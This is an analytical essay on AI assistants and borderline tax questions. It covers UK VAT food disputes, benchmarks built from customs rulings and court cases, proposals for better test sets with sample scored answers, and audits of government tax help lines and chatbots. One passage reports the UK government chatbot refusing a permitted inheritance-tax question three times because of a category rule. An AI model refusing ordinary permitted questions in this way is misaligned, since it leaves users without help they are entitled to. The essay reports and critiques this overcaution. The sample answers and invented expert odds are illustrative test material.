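The tribunal added that even a clear approval would not have protected Morrisons, because the company had left out important facts. The officer thought the bags were "essentially plain paper", but they had a plastic layer to stop leaks, and expert evidence showed that a tightly wrapped chicken stayed warmer in one than in a foil-lined bag. Morrisons also took the chickens off sale after two hours, while they were still well above room temperature, so it never sold them cold. Nobody accused the company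 of deception, and it may not have known how well its bags held heat.

HMRC's published guidance did not help Morrisons either, because it listed chickens in "packaging designed to prevent leakage of hot fluids or grease" as standard-rated. An assistant that found this passage in 2013 and asked what the bags were made of could have revealed the problem years before the assessment.

The First-tier Tribunal applied the conditions that Lord Justice Bingham set out in 1990 for relying on an individual ruling. The taxpayer must disclose all the relevant facts, state the ruling it wants, make clear that it wants a fully considered one, and explain how it will use the answer. The reply must be clear and free of relevant qualifications. A business may ask about each of the five tests separately, as long as it makes clear each time that it wants a ruling. Even a taxpayer who meets these conditions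 must show that it would be highly unfair for HMRC to go back on the ruling. HMRC can withdraw a ruling for the future if it gives reasonable notice.

Another tribunal might refuse to hear such an argument. On that question, this one followed an earlier Upper Tribunal view that it considered non-binding and probably wrong, though not plainly wrong. It also quoted the Upper Tribunal's advice that one First-tier panel should follow another unless convinced that the earlier decision was mistaken. A First-tier decision on a similar product is therefore more useful to a seller than its non-binding status suggests.

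### A referral for an oat bar

Suppose a small manufacturer plans to sell a baked bar of oats, syrup and dried fruit, with no chocolate, and asks an assistant whether to charge VAT. The reply "Please consult a tax adviser" would give her almost no information. A better referral, using the decisions described earlier, might read as follows.

> Your bar is probably standard-rated unless it counts as a cake or a biscuit, which is open to argument. If it is a cake or a plain biscuit, you charge no VAT, however people eat it. If it is neither, you charge 20% if it is sweetened food that people normally eat with their fingers. The first effect of that rule, in 1988, was to tax cereal bars. The closest decision in your favour is the Jaffa Cakes case of 1991, where the tribunal found the product enough like a cake even though it also had features of a biscuit and people ate it with their fingers.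 But its base was sponge, and yours is oats. The closest decision against you is DuelFuel, from 2024, which standard-rated an oat flapjack packaged with a cake or brownie. Those packs were designed for sport, which may set them apart from your bar. Neither decision binds the next tribunal. You can ask HMRC in writing for a ruling on whether the bar is zero-rated, explaining that you will use the answer to set your price. The request should include the packet design, the full recipe, how you make the bar, its size and texture, whether it hardens or softens as it goes stale, where shops will put it, and when and how people eat it, even where these facts count against you. It would help to keep a copy. A phone call is not enough, and a customs tariff ruling answers a different question.

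Before sending this, a working assistant should search for decisions on other cereal bars and flapjacks, and replace these two cases if it finds closer ones. It should also give her a link to each decision so she can confirm it exists.

The list of facts comes from the legal test. A manufacturer may not realise that how her bar goes stale could matter, just as Morrisons may not have realised that its bags mattered. If HMRC rules against her, she can appeal, as Ferrero did successfully over its Nutella biscuits.

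### When the user cannot pay or wait

For the American designer with the doubtful $30,000 expense, the full fee for a letter ruling is about six times the $7,200 of tax at stake. By the cost formula used earlier, a ruling could save her at most an expected $1,200, which is less than even the lowest reduced fee, so advising her to request one is useless. An assistant would help her more by citing the real authorities on each side and explaining how to disclose the position on her return.

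A taxpayer already in a dispute has even fewer options, because she ordinarily cannot get a ruling. Bloomberg Government reports that people without a lawyer bring more than three-quarters of the Tax Court's cases. These people need citations they can open and check. The court can impose penalties of up to $25,000 for frivolous or groundless arguments, although a former Justice Department tax lawyer doubts that this power covers every mistake an AI might cause.

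Importers with little money can at least search CROSS for rulings on similar goods. Those rulings do not protect them as a ruling issued to them would, but they show how the agency has reasoned.

If the oat bar goes on sale in three weeks, HMRC's reply may come too late to help its maker set the first price. The assistant should then help her choose a VAT treatment for the meantime and work out how much money is at risk. If she expects to take £6,000 before HMRC replies and decides to charge no VAT, she could owe £1,000. She can set that sum aside from the start and still apply for the ruling.

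## Test sets built from rulings and disputes

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether an assistant would advise the maker of the oat bar well. Rulings and court decisions seem to be a good source, because each describes a real product or taxpayer and states how an official or a judge classified it. Researchers have built test sets from US customs rulings and from Korean and Chinese court cases. Nobody appears to have published one for British VAT disputes about food.

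### Customs rulings as test questions

Goods imported into the United States need a ten-digit tariff code. The first six digits come from an international system, and the last four are specific to the US. *ATLAS* (Yuvraj and Devarakonda, 2025) tested whether language models could find the right codes for products in CROSS, the public database of US customs rulings.

The researchers, who work for Flexify.AI, used a program to collect 18,731 rulings covering 2,992 codes. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, turned each ruling letter into a question about a product, with the correct code and a justification for it. The researchers set aside 200 random rulings for testing. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on most of the rest and named the result Atlas.

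| Model | All ten digits right | First six digits right |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 25.0% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking | 13.5% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B without the training | 2.1% | 20.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.5% | 8.0% |

With 200 questions, the margin of error on Atlas's 40% is about seven points either way, so its lead over GPT-5 on full codes is probably real. On the first six digits, Atlas got 115 right and GPT-5 got 111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Atlas's advantage therefore came mostly from the US-specific digits at the end of the codes. The figures for the untrained Llama model seem to come from only about 140 of the 200 rulings.

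Nobody appears to have published later scores on these 200 rulings, and every model in the table dates from 2025 or earlier. The closest newer results come from a test set that doesn't use rulings. *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) covers 632 products from a large online marketplace, with the sellers' messy descriptions. Two customs experts chose a code for each product, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The best AI system chose the correct ten-digit code for 46.8% of the products and the correct six-digit code for 62.4%.

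*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, May 2026) reports 64.2% accuracy at six digits on the same products for a system that works through the tariff in fixed steps. The system returns three candidate codes, each with a confidence score, points for and against, and quotations from the legal notes. The experts' code was among the three 78.3% of the time. An importer with a borderline product may learn more from that list than from a single code.

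An earlier comparison of commercial tools is now mainly of historical interest. *Benchmarking Harmonized Tariff Schedule Classification Models* (Judy, 2024) used 100 rulings drawn at random from CROSS, some of which covered more than one product, for a total of 103 products. Tarifflo's tool found 91 of the ten-digit codes and Zonos's found 45. Avalara, whose staff classify products by hand with help from AI, found 82. A prototype from the World Customs Organization found 13, although it only had to match six digits. Judy's contact address is at Tarifflo, so the test came from the company whose tool scored highest. Most of the published percentages are based on 102 products instead of 103.

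### Disputes over a vague phrase

Tariff codes number in the thousands, whereas a food seller usually chooses between two VAT rates. Some test sets made from court cases are closer to that two-way choice. Korean law cancels a tax penalty if the taxpayer had a "justifiable reason" for failing to comply, but the statute does not define the phrase, so courts interpret it case by case. *Taxation Perspectives from Large Language Models* (Choi, Suh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLAT, a test built from 100 of these disputes, 50 decided for the taxpayer and 50 against.

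OpenAI's o3 model extracted the facts and both sides' arguments from each judgment. A tax professional then checked that each extract was accurate, contained enough information and did not reveal the outcome. The tested model had to classify the penalty as lawful or unlawful, or answer "don't know".

The best score, 0.79, went to o3, which answered every question and got 65% right. The score is higher than o3's accuracy because it combines the share of answered questions that a model got right (*a*) with the share of questions it answered (*b*), using the formula 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*). Guessing every answer by coin toss would score 0.67, more than GPT-4.1's 0.65, even though GPT-4.1 was right on 66% of the 64 questions it answered. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o3 would score 30, GPT-4.1 about 20 and guessing 0.

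In many of the difficult disputes, the tax office had misled the taxpayer. Korean law holds taxpayers responsible for their own returns but also protects people who reasonably relied on an official statement, and the models struggled when these principles conflicted. Choi and colleagues sorted 64 cases as hard and 36 as easy. On the cases it answered, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83% for easy cases to 32% for hard ones. Part of that gap may come from the sorting, because the researchers started by checking which cases several models had got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on the hard cases (70%) than on the easy ones (65%).

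In a second version of the test, the models chose among four options that each included a reason. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 83%, up from 55% when it chose between "lawful" and "unlawful", evidently because seeing the possible reasons helped. A shopkeeper gives an assistant only her facts, so a test that lists the reasons will probably overstate how well the assistant would do for her.

*Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses Chinese court cases about 16 vague concepts. One is "dwelling", which matters because theft from a dwelling usually carries a heavier punishment than ordinary theft. It is unclear whether a dormitory, a tent or a motorhome qualifies. In one case, a man visited a prostitute at her home and then stole from her. The court held that her room was a place of business and therefore not a dwelling.

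Each judgment in this collection has separate sections for the facts and the court's reasoning. The researchers had a model read the reasoning and record whether the court had applied the concept. The model under test saw only the facts. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the court 71% of the time unaided, 72% with an explanation written by legal professionals, and 75% with an explanation that a model had compiled from earlier cases. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 67%, because the concept applied in about two-thirds of the test cases.

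### Questions with an agreed answer

In contrast, every question in Bock, Molisee and colleagues' *TaxCalcBench* (2025) has an answer that ordinary software can calculate. The set contains 51 invented US federal tax returns for 2024. Tax software analysts wrote the cases, and a conventional tax program checked the results. In mid-2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every graded line right in 32% of its attempts. Allowing an error of up to $5 per line raised this to 52%.

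Some of the failures were tiny. In one case, Claude Opus 4 calculated the tax for a head of household with $26,000 of taxable income by applying the percentage for each tax band, and got $2,789. The IRS requires people with incomes below $100,000 to use a printed table, which gives $2,792, so the model's answer was indisputably wrong, by $3.

Human experts also agree on most routine questions. *Performance of LLMs on VITA test* (Gogani-Khiabani, Trivedi and Chyi, 2025) used 130 questions from an exam for volunteers who help people on low incomes with their US tax returns. The IRS does not publish the answers, so an accountant and a tax preparer answered the questions separately. After meeting for three hours, they disagreed on only two.

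Such questions can test whether an assistant knows the rules and can calculate, but an assistant could answer them all correctly without having to recognise a borderline case.

### Clues in the question

The person who describes the product in a ruling already knows how the case ended. GPT-4o-mini wrote the ATLAS questions from the full rulings, including the correct codes. A description written with the answer known can give it away by mentioning the one detail that mattered and leaving out the rest. Yuvraj and Devarakonda note that some rulings depend on whether a semiconductor wafer is partially or fully fabricated. An importer who does not know this might write only "silicon wafers", whereas a description based on the ruling would probably include the stage of fabrication.

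Nobody appears to have measured how much these clues raise scores. Even with the clues, GPT-5 found only a quarter of the full codes in ATLAS. But a high score on a test set like this would not show that an assistant can help someone who leaves out the important fact.

*Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), which covers Korean civil and administrative cases, notes that the "Facts" section of a judgment often omits details that the court relied on. The paper therefore uses a model to collect facts from the whole judgment. This gives a fuller account but increases the risk of including the court's conclusions.

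A model may also have read the ruling during training, which Yang and colleagues cite as a weakness of tests built from public customs rulings. A common check is to reword the question, because a model relying on memory should then do worse. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues changed names, ages and phrasing in the exam questions, with confusing results. GPT-4's score on basic true-or-false questions rose from 66% to 91%, while its score on basic multiple-choice questions fell from 83% to 67%. Changing names would probably not stop a model from recognising a product as distinctive as an orange-flavoured sponge disc topped with chocolate.

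Another problem is that tools that search rulings may find the one a test question came from. Tarifflo's tool cites past rulings to support its answers, and Judy does not say whether the tool could search the 100 rulings in the test. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the judgment behind each question from the collection their models could search.

### Labels that are wrong, outdated or disputed

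The label is the answer that a test set treats as correct. A VAT test built from HMRC's rulings in 2023 would have labelled Nutella biscuits "standard-rated" and marked down an assistant that gave the answer the First-tier Tribunal reached in 2025. US customs rulings can change too. Yuvraj and Devarakonda mention filtering and cleaning their rulings but do not describe checking for revocations.

A label can also become outdated when the law changes. The 2022 edition of the international tariff system added a heading for flat-panel display modules, so a 2021 ruling that correctly classified a phone screen could give the wrong code today.

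Using experts instead of rulings does not remove the problem. Yang and colleagues had another senior expert recode a tenth of their products, and that expert disagreed with only 2% of the labels. But Zhang and colleagues reached a very different view when they examined the 226 products on which their system's six-digit code differed from the label. A language model assessed each disagreement, and a person with customs training then confirmed or overrode the result.

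They thought the rules supported their system's answer in 96 cases and the label in 34. Another 13 had faulty data, and in another 83 they thought professionals could reasonably disagree. One of those 83 was an HDMI cable, which could count as a coaxial cable or as another kind of conductor with connectors, and customs offices in different countries treat it differently. Some labels do look wrong, such as the one that gave a pair of Nike running shoes the code for "other" footwear, although the tariff has a code that names training shoes.

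The auditors were judging their own system, and the person saw the language model's opinion before giving their own, so the 96 may be too high. The auditors say crediting the 96 cases and the 13 with faulty data would raise the system's accuracy from 64.2% to about 85.8%, but their counts give 81.5%. Even so, the 83 doubtful products make up 13% of the whole set, and for each one the test marks one reasonable answer right and another wrong.

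Marking written answers automatically can introduce another error. *TaxPraBen* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 500 questions that people posted on the message board of China's tax authority, and scores a model's answers by how closely the text resembles a reference answer. "The snack is zero-rated" and "the snack is not zero-rated" differ by one word, so this method could treat them as nearly equivalent. The questions are still valuable because they show what people ask before any dispute begins.

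### Why decided disputes are unusual

In 1984 the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein explained why the disputes that reach a decision differ from those that don't. If both sides expect the same result, they can save the cost of a hearing by settling, so a case goes to a hearing when they disagree enough about who will win.

Let *T* be the tax at stake and *C* the two sides' combined cost of a hearing. Let *s* be the seller's estimate of its chance of winning, and *h* the tax authority's estimate of that same chance. The seller will insist on a settlement worth at least *sT* minus its own costs. The authority will concede at most *hT* plus its own costs. They cannot agree if

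(*s* − *h*) × *T* > *C*.

If £100,000 of tax is at stake and the combined costs of a hearing are £30,000, a dispute will reach a tribunal only if the two sides' estimates of the seller's chance of winning differ by more than 30 percentage points. A dispute over an ordinary chocolate bar would never get that far, because the seller might put its chance at 3% and the authority might put it at 1%. A dispute over an oversized marshmallow could, if the seller put its chance at 75% and the authority put it at 40%. Two well-informed sides are most likely to disagree that much when the product is near the boundary.

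The same formula explains why small sellers are missing from the record. If only £1,000 of tax is at stake, spending £30,000 on a case isn't worthwhile, however much the two sides disagree. A market trader's borderline snack may be as hard to classify as a supermarket's, but it will probably never lead to a decision that researchers could use.

In the simplest version of the theory, where both sides have equal stakes, each side wins about half of the closest cases. The stakes in tax disputes are often unequal, because a ruling on one snack may affect the tax on many others, so HMRC has more to lose than the seller. Other legal systems select cases differently. Luo and colleagues found that the vague concept applied in more than ten cases for every one where it didn't. They suggest that prosecutors mainly bring strong cases to court, which would make those cases clearer than average. They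 had to leave out many of the "yes" cases to get a more balanced test.

Customs rulings probably include more easy questions, since an importer can request a ruling without being in a dispute. But they still don't cover much of ordinary trade. Yang and colleagues' experts searched CROSS for rulings related to the study's 632 marketplace products and very rarely found one.

For these reasons, a score on decided disputes is a poor estimate of everyday accuracy. Suppose an assistant classifies 60% of disputed products correctly and 98% of ordinary ones. If one in 50 real questions concerns a product as difficult as the disputed ones, its everyday accuracy is 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 98%, or about 97%. To calculate this for a real assistant, a researcher would need both scores and a sample of users' questions to estimate how many are difficult.

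### How to build a better set

A set meant to test borderline tax questions could avoid most of these problems if its builders took the following steps.

1. Sample disputes and match each with an undisputed case. Take every suitable decision from a chosen period, including the obscure ones. Pair each disputed product with a similar one that nobody argues about, such as Mega Marshmallows with a bag of regular marshmallows. Without the undisputed cases, an assistant could do well by calling everything doubtful.
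2. State the facts as the user knew them. Use packaging, recipes and letters from before the decision, and give the writing to someone who has not read the outcome. If an ordinary seller would have left out an important fact, leave it out and record it separately as missing.
3. Fix the date of the law. Put the date in the question, and block the assistant from searching anything published later.
4. Record every decision in the chain. Note who decided, on what grounds, and whether an appeal was possible, pending or finished. This replaces the single label with a history, and the builders can update it when a court overturns a decision.
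5. Have experts give odds. Ask at least five tax advisers, separately, for the chance of each result on the chosen date, before they learn how the case ended. Keep all their answers as well as the median. Five estimates of 50% and a spread from 10% to 90% have the same median, but the spread shows that the experts themselves disagree.
6. Hold out recent decisions. Use some that came after the model's training data ends, and keep those questions private. Replace them as newer models appear.
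7. Add pairs that differ in one decisive fact. One pair could be a sausage roll from a heated cabinet and the same roll sold cold from an open shelf. Give credit only if the assistant gets both right, since guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Add other pairs that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the seller's name, to check that the answer stays the same.

The experts' time would be expensive. Checking each PLAT case took one professional 30 to 40 minutes. If five advisers each spent 35 minutes on each of 100 disputes, they would need about 290 hours in total just to give their odds. The odds will also be more trustworthy for obscure cases, because the experts may have heard of the famous ones.

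Finding enough recent disputes could be even harder. A single area of tax may produce only a few dozen suitable decisions in several years. With 30 questions, the margin of error on a score of 50% is about 18 points either way. Builders could combine several areas of tax, but should then report results for each, because a good score on customs codes is weak evidence of accuracy on business expenses.

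### A scoring sheet

The sheet below is for scoring an assistant's answer to a borderline question out of 12, with up to two points for each of six parts. A single mark for the conclusion would ignore most of these parts.

| Part | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Correctly says whether the question is settled, provisional or open on that date, and gives a treatment to use for now | Gives a treatment but omits or overstates how settled it is | Contradicts the latest decision, or gives no treatment |
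| Odds | Within 10 percentage points of the experts' median | Within 25 points | Further away, or no view |
| Deciding test | States the legal test in force and the fact it depends on | States only one of these | States neither, or uses an outdated test |
| Missing facts | Asks for a fact that could change the answer and explains why | Asks without explaining why | Does not ask |
| Source | Names a real authority and explains its standing | Names a real authority only | Names none, or one that is invented or overturned |
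| Referral | Says who can settle the question and what to ask them | Suggests an adviser in general terms | Gives none |

An answer of "zero-rated" with no odds given counts as odds of 100%. The same sheet can mark undisputed cases, with one adjustment. An assistant should get full marks for missing facts and referral if it asks no questions and refers the user to no one, because the user needs neither. For a regular marshmallow, the experts' odds of standard-rating would be close to 100%, so an assistant that said "70%" would lose both points for odds.

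The equal weights and the 10- and 25-point limits are judgment calls. A developer might reasonably count an invented source as a failure of the whole answer, since a user could repeat it to HMRC. The sheet also leaves out how much money an error would cost. Jurayj and colleagues' method of pricing mistakes could add this where the sums are known.

### The marshmallow dispute as two test items

The marshmallow litigation can provide two test items with the same question but different dates. A shop asks, "We sell 550 g bags of Mega Marshmallows. Do we charge VAT on them?" The shop includes a photograph of the bag and says it keeps the marshmallows with its barbecue goods in summer. The experts' odds in this example are invented.

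| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the question | 1 October 2022 | 1 September 2025 |
| Latest decision | The First-tier Tribunal found for the seller, and HMRC could still appeal | The Court of Appeal rejected the earlier reasoning and sent the case to a new tribunal |
| Deciding test | Whether the product is confectionery on an overall view, with HMRC's argument about eating with the fingers unresolved | Whether people normally eat it with their fingers |
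| Missing fact | How customers eat the marshmallows | How customers eat the marshmallows |
| Experts' median odds of zero-rating | 65% | 50% |
| Result in March 2026 | Zero-rated | Zero-rated |

A confident assistant gives the same answer on both dates:

> No. The First-tier Tribunal decided in September 2022 that Mega Marshmallows are not confectionery, so they are zero-rated.

A hedged assistant answers the 2022 question like this:

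> You probably don't need to charge VAT on them. On 21 September 2022 the First-tier Tribunal found them zero-rated after weighing their size, marketing and likely use. That decision does not bind other tribunals, and HMRC can still appeal. The tribunal also gave little attention to HMRC's argument that people eat them with their fingers. I think there is about a 70% chance that they stay zero-rated, so you could charge no VAT for now. You may want to speak to a tax adviser.

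In 2025 it gives a different answer:

> The question is still open. In March the Court of Appeal, whose decisions bind the tribunals, rejected the reasoning that had favoured the seller, and a new tribunal will decide whether people normally eat these marshmallows with their fingers. I think there's about a 65% chance they will be zero-rated, so you could charge no VAT for now and set aside the amount you might owe. You could also ask HMRC in writing how it will treat your sales until the tribunal decides. Do your customers buy them for roasting or as a snack?

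| Part | Confident, 2022 | Hedged, 2022 | Confident, 2025 | Hedged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Odds | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Deciding test | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Missing facts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Source | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Referral | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 12 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

The same confident answer scores three points in 2022 and zero in 2025, because by then a higher court has rejected its reasoning. The hedged answers lose points too. In 2022 the assistant doesn't ask how customers eat the marshmallows. In 2025 it asks but doesn't explain why this matters, and its odds are 15 percentage points above the experts'. An answer that only hedges, such as "It depends, so please consult a tax adviser", would score only one point on either date.

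A test with the single label "zero-rated" might mark the hedged 2025 answer wrong for calling the question open, although it was open at the time.

Scoring an assistant's stated probability against the final result also favours the confident answer if the test has only this one dispute. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the confident answer gets a perfect 0 in 2025 and the hedged one gets 0.12. The hedged assistant does better over ten disputes in which sellers win five. It scores 0.27 if it says "65%" each time, while an assistant that always says "zero-rated" with certainty scores 0.50.

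## Audits of tax help lines and chatbots

Auditors and journalists have tested the help that taxpayers use by phoning tax agencies, visiting their offices and typing questions into chatbots. Few if any of their questions were borderline. But when an assistant tells a user to contact the tax office, the referral helps only if the office answers correctly, and its answers are often wrong.

### Phoning the Canada Revenue Agency

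Between February and May 2025, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada made 167 calls to the help lines of the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), the country's tax authority. On each call, auditors asked up to five general questions that staff could answer without opening a tax account. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports the results.

| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
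|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The auditors also checked 153 recordings of ordinary calls, 51 on each subject. On individual taxes, staff were accurate on 93% of enquiries about the caller's own account and 50% of general ones. The 50% figure probably comes from very few calls, because only about a fifth of all calls are general. Some general callers only wanted contact details for another part of the agency, which may be why staff did better with general callers than with the auditors.

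The CRA replied in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* that the 17% came from only 50 calls. If those calls are treated as independent, the 95% range is roughly 9% to 30%, which is still poor. The agency also argued that general enquiries depend on people's circumstances, leave "less room for precise answers" and require "informed judgment".

This objection would be serious if the auditors had marked reasonable answers to borderline questions as wrong. Their report does not list the questions, so outsiders cannot check whether they did. But the agency's explanation is mostly about missing facts, which staff can ask callers for. The agency also agreed with the auditors' recommendations on accuracy.

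The CRA reports a much higher figure from its own monitoring, 92%, and repeated it in *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026). Much of the gap comes from the mix of calls. If 80% of calls concern the caller's own account, and staff answer 93% of those and 17% of the rest correctly, overall accuracy is about 78%.

The agency's reviewers are also more lenient than the auditors. In a sample of calls about business tax, the reviewers had rated every call accurate and complete, while the auditors rated 90% accurate and 50% complete. One reviewer had passed a call after assessing only one answer, although the others were wrong.

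Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of a staff member's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule made up 45%. An employee who spent five extra minutes explaining that a classification was doubtful would have gained little and could have lost marks for the longer call.

### What six questions establish

The auditors also put six questions, two on each subject, to Charlie, the CRA's scripted chatbot, and to other public AI tools that they did not name. Charlie answered two correctly and the other tools answered five. A news story reposted by Unpublished as *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025) used Charlie's result to report that the chatbot was wrong 66% of the time.

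Six questions are too few to give a reliable accuracy rate. The 95% confidence interval for true accuracy runs from 4% to 78% with two right answers out of six, and from 36% to nearly 100% with five.

The comparison between them is also weak. Both answered the same questions, so only the questions on which they differed can show which is better. If Charlie also failed the one question that the other tools missed, there were three questions that the other tools got right and Charlie got wrong, and none the other way round. If the two were equally good, a three-to-none split in either direction would happen by chance one time in four. If Charlie instead got that one question right, the split was four to one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance three times in eight.

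Thirty questions with the same pattern would have been convincing, because they would have produced 15 differences, all in the same direction. That would happen by chance about once in 16,000 tries.

The result casts some doubt on an earlier internal test in which Charlie met a 70% accuracy threshold, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025). A chatbot that is right 70% of the time would answer two or fewer of six questions correctly about 7% of the time.

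### Ninety per cent before release

In November 2025 the CRA replaced its scripted chatbot, Charlie, with a generative version that writes its own answers. iPhone in Canada reports that the new version was "approximately 90%" accurate in tests before release, and that the agency says it cannot confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction.

The CRA could estimate accuracy by reviewing a sample of interactions. If true accuracy is 90%, a random sample of 1,000 answers would measure it to within about two percentage points. At five minutes per answer, checking them would take about 83 hours, and the CRA already reviews more than 100,000 phone recordings a year. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), another part of the Canadian government, reported accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three trials of a different AI service, with between 1,763 and 3,222 questions in each. That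 service covers government information in general, so its results are weak evidence of accuracy on tax questions.

*Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA this tax* (2026) reports that the CRA's new chatbot received more than 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April 2026. The CRA does not appear to have published an accuracy figure for the chatbot in real use. At 90% accuracy, about 65,700 answers would have been wrong.

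AllMind's *Can you trust the CRA's AI-powered chatbot?* summarises an article on a small outside test, in which the tax expert Joseph Devaney held nine conversations with the chatbot and found one plainly wrong response. That result is consistent with the agency's 90% figure, but also with a true accuracy of 52%. The chatbot struggled with vague prompts, such as one about reporting a bare trust, in which one person holds property purely on another's behalf. People can be part of one without realising it, so this question is closer to a borderline classification than most in the other tests.

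The consumer organisation Which? reports that the British government's new chatbot, available in the Gov.uk app, also scored 90% in its final testing. The chatbot answers only from official guidance and is not allowed to act as a professional adviser. A Which? writer asked it three times how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate, and it refused to answer each time. When she asked about tax on rent, it gave the main thresholds but did not explain that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses.

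The chatbot seems to refuse questions because of a rule about which kinds it may answer, not because of doubt about the law. A chatbot designed this way might refuse a question with a settled answer, and might confidently answer a doubtful one if the question looked like a request for information.

### Why the IRS could not evaluate its chats

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined the IRS's chat services for people who owe tax or have not filed a return: a chatbot with pre-written responses and a live chat with IRS staff. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) concludes that the IRS had not assessed whether either service was accurate or effective, although it had made the live chat permanent in June 2025.

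The available data had basic errors. One report showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed no more than three. IRS technical staff suspected that employees were leaving finished chats open, which would have inflated the recorded length and number of simultaneous chats. As of December 2025, they had not confirmed the cause.

Employees were also supposed to record one outcome for each chat, but some recorded none and others recorded several. The reports for 2023 and 2024 therefore showed 635,684 outcomes for 613,056 chats. Even correct records would not have measured accuracy, because "resolved" included chats in which the employee only referred the taxpayer to another part of the IRS.

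The chatbot ended its sessions with a two-question survey and thanked users for feedback that would help improve the service, but IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the responses. MeriTalk reports that 80% of taxpayers in IRS surveys found the agency's chatbots unhelpful. Such ratings are a poor measure of accuracy, because users may dislike a correct answer or like a wrong one.

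TIGTA tested the chatbot in March 2025. Of the 206 routes through its menus, 29 led to responses that needed improvement, such as a broken link or a form with no instructions. When TIGTA typed 53 terms into the search box, the chatbot failed to recognise or gave an insufficient response to 44 of them, and some terms produced lines of programming code. The IRS says it has since fixed the links and the insufficient responses.

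These faults would frustrate someone trying to pay a tax bill, but they show little about how the chatbot handles legal doubt. It is meant to help with payments, notices and missing returns, and it can only return prewritten text.

### Ninety-one visits to IRS offices

The IRS also answers questions in person at more than 360 walk-in centres. For *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate* (2026), TIGTA staff made 91 unannounced visits during the 2025 filing season, posing as taxpayers. On each visit they asked one of three questions:

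- A newly married person files jointly, and learns that the IRS used her spouse's previous refund to pay an old tax debt. Can she get her share of any refund this year? (20 wrong answers)
- Someone bought a home last year and then sold it to relocate for work. Is tax due on the sale? (4 wrong answers)
- Can a parent claim a credit for a dependent child's college tuition? (4 wrong answers)

The visitors received full assistance on 61 visits, and on 28 of those (46%) the answer was wrong. On another 19 visits, staff such as front-desk greeters gave a brief answer that was incomplete or inaccurate. In total, 47 of the 80 answers (59%) were incomplete or inaccurate. On the remaining 11 visits, security guards turned the visitors away or the office was unexpectedly closed.

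The 46% error rate depends heavily on the choice of questions, because the question about the spouse's debt produced 20 of the 28 errors. TIGTA does not report how often its staff asked each question, so readers cannot calculate an error rate for each one. It also chose centres near its own staff and warns that the results cannot be projected to all centres. An earlier round of visits had a similar result, though: 8 of 19 assisted visitors received inaccurate or incomplete answers (TIGTA, 2025).

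TIGTA took its correct answers from a tool that IRS staff must use for tax-law questions. Like the public Interactive Tax Assistant, the tool produces an answer from responses to questions about the taxpayer's situation. Staff did not always open it. The errors do not show that the law was difficult, because the agency already had the answers. The method would also miss any mistake in the tool, because an employee who repeated the mistake would be marked correct.

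IRS managers said some staff had tried to answer questions beyond their training. Language models also answer some questions they should decline. During the earlier visits, staff at two centres told the auditors to book an appointment because nobody there was trained in the topic. This was inconvenient but safer than guessing.

TIGTA listened to 200 recorded calls to two IRS phone lines and judged that 52 callers (26%) did not receive quality service, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *About a quarter of callers to two IRS lines got poor service*. That measure covers more than accuracy, so it is not comparable with the walk-in figure.

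### A test of general chatbots

Woock's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* describes a test that the personal finance website NerdWallet ran for the 2026 tax season. Three testers each asked ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity seven questions, producing 63 transcripts. They used the default version of each chatbot, as most people would.

Three of the questions came from an IRS practice quiz for tax preparers, and each had one correct answer. The other four were open-ended. In one, a first-time filer asked how to prepare, how filing works and what it costs. Others were requests to estimate a tax bill and to recommend tax software.

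For each open-ended question, the testers had the details of an invented taxpayer and revealed some of them only if the chatbot asked. This is a good way to test whether a chatbot asks for missing facts. One of the invented taxpayers was a 19-year-old student living on campus in Massachusetts, with a family home and a summer job in New York. She had also traded cryptocurrency and won $700 from betting.

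NerdWallet graded each set of three transcripts from 1 to 5 on several scales. For factual accuracy, a 5 meant no errors, a 2 meant an error with limited consequences, and a 1 meant an error that could seriously affect the taxpayer. For follow-up questions, the lowest mark went to a chatbot that missed a major fact and gave faulty advice as a result. Other scales covered clarity, whether the chatbot addressed every question, and agreement with NerdWallet's own views.

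The chatbots got nearly all the quiz questions right. On the open-ended questions, they sometimes gave a standard deduction that was wrong by nearly $3,000, suggested an electric-car credit that was no longer available, or told the taxpayer to file in the wrong state. They stated these errors as confidently as their correct answers. Replies also varied between testers who used the same prompt, as in the experiments on repeated questions.

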